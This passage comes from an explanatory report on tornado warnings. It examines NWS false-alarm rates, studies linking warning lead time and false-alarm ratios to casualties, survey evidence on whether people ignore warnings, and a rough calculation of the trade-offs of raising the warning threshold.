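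The NWS issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, according to a presentation by its director, Graham (2026). If 71% were false, the most that the goal allows, about 2,140 were false alarms. The Department of Commerce's *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026) defers the year's performance results to the department's 2027 budget documents.

### Casualties and the first 15 minutes

In a 2008 study, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter tested whether longer warnings save lives, using data on tornadoes in the contiguous United States from 1986 to 2002. They compared casualties at different lead times with casualties without a warning, using a statistical model to adjust for other differences between tornadoes.

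Tornado warnings reduced injuries by about 32% on average, and by more than 40% at some lead times, according to Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*. Deaths also fell as lead time rose to about 15 minutes, but longer lead times were associated with more deaths than no warning at all.

The result for deaths is fragile because only about 300 of the 18,000 tornadoes killed anyone, which leaves few in each lead-time group. In the conference version of the study, *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times and Tornado Casualties* (2006), Simmons and Sutter acknowledge that the result is highly sensitive to several killer tornadoes. They have suggested that people may leave shelter if no tornado appears soon, because they decide the warning was false. That is plausible, but these data cannot distinguish this effect from chance. A simpler explanation, that the most violent tornadoes get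 the longest warnings, looks unlikely, because Brooks and Correia found nearly the same mean lead time for weak and strong tornadoes over those years.

The study gives little reason to believe that long warnings kill people, but it also doesn't show that warnings beyond 15 minutes save more lives. That would make sense if most people need only a few minutes to reach a basement or an inner room. The NWS advises people in mobile homes and cars to go to another shelter, which can take longer, so longer warnings could help them even if an average over everyone shows no benefit.

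Emergency services may also be able to use warnings issued much earlier. In March 2025, NWS forecasters using the experimental Warn-on-Forecast system alerted first responders in Carter County, Missouri, more than two hours before a strong tornado, according to the National Severe Storms Laboratory's report *2025 In a Flash*. We can't tell from one success how many such alerts would be false.

### Does the public stop listening?

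In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter tested whether people are less likely to heed warnings where false alarms are common. Using data on tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, they added each area's recent false-alarm ratio to a similar model. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The ranges seem to come from different ways of defining an area and its recent past, so they are not confidence intervals.

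They also found that false alarms and lead time affected casualties about equally. They concluded that the NWS could not reduce casualties simply by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by accepting more missed tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

The study has no data on whether people took shelter. Places where tornadoes are hard to forecast may also be more dangerous for other reasons, such as poor visibility or weak housing. The model can adjust only for the differences it includes, so these conditions could account for some of the apparent effect of false alarms.

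Studies that ask people directly have often found no such effect. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) cites studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes in which false alarms did not seem to make people ignore later warnings. The paper's own survey helps explain how these studies and the casualty figures could both be right. Between 2008 and 2010, the researchers telephoned 804 people in 17 counties soon after a tornado or a tornado warning, and asked them what they had done and how common false alarms were in their area.

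About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although more than half the warnings in most of the areas were false. Once the researchers adjusted for other factors, a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were. The actual ratio predicted whether residents had acted on the latest warning, but their impression did not. Each additional 10 percentage points in a county's ratio went with about 18% lower odds that a resident took some protective action. If half the people in one county act, that implies about 45% in a county whose ratio is 10 points higher.

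A survey that asks whether people are tired of false alarms could miss a real effect on behaviour. People may forget individual false alarms but still have learned from them, or from their neighbours, that they can wait for more information. They also disagree about what a false alarm is. About 41% of respondents described it as a forecast that did not come true, and 35% as a warning issued without good reason. The second group might not count a warning for a threatening storm that produced no tornado.

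The type of hazard could also matter. A hurricane gives people days to check other sources, so an earlier false alarm may have little influence. With a tornado, someone who spends ten minutes looking for confirmation may use up the whole warning.

Trainor and colleagues urge caution about their result. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part, and 31% of respondents were over 65, compared with 13% of the counties' population. The comparison also uses false-alarm ratios from only 17 counties, so a few unusual counties could strongly affect the result. As in the casualty study, something else about the counties might explain both their false alarms and their residents' behaviour. The two studies found associations in the same direction, which makes an effect of false alarms more likely, but they do not establish its size.

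### The loss from one warning to the next

The robot and agent experiments treated each run separately. A robot that resets after a false alarm responds to the next alarm in the same way. People may not, which is also the concern with alert fatigue among hospital staff. If a family shelters during a false alarm in March and ignores a correct warning in May, a test that scores each warning separately counts the first as a little wasted time and the second as a successful detection.

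Such losses could in principle justify a higher threshold. As a rough check using the figures above, suppose half the people who are warned act. If forecasters detect 66% of tornadoes in advance, 33% of the people in their paths act before the tornado arrives. If a higher threshold lowers detection to 53%, 62% of those warned would have to act to keep that share at 33%.

In the signal detection example, raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm ratio by about 6 percentage points. If people responded to that drop as the differences between counties in Trainor and colleagues' study suggest, the share who act would rise to about 53%, or to about 57% using the study's stronger estimate for taking shelter. In either case, fewer people would act in time than before the threshold was raised.

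This does not show that the higher threshold caused more deaths. The additional misses were mostly weak tornadoes, which rarely kill, and the calculation leaves out the time people saved by not sheltering needlessly. People might also take years to notice that warnings had become more reliable. To measure that delay, researchers would have to follow the same households through many warnings, before and after a change in the threshold.
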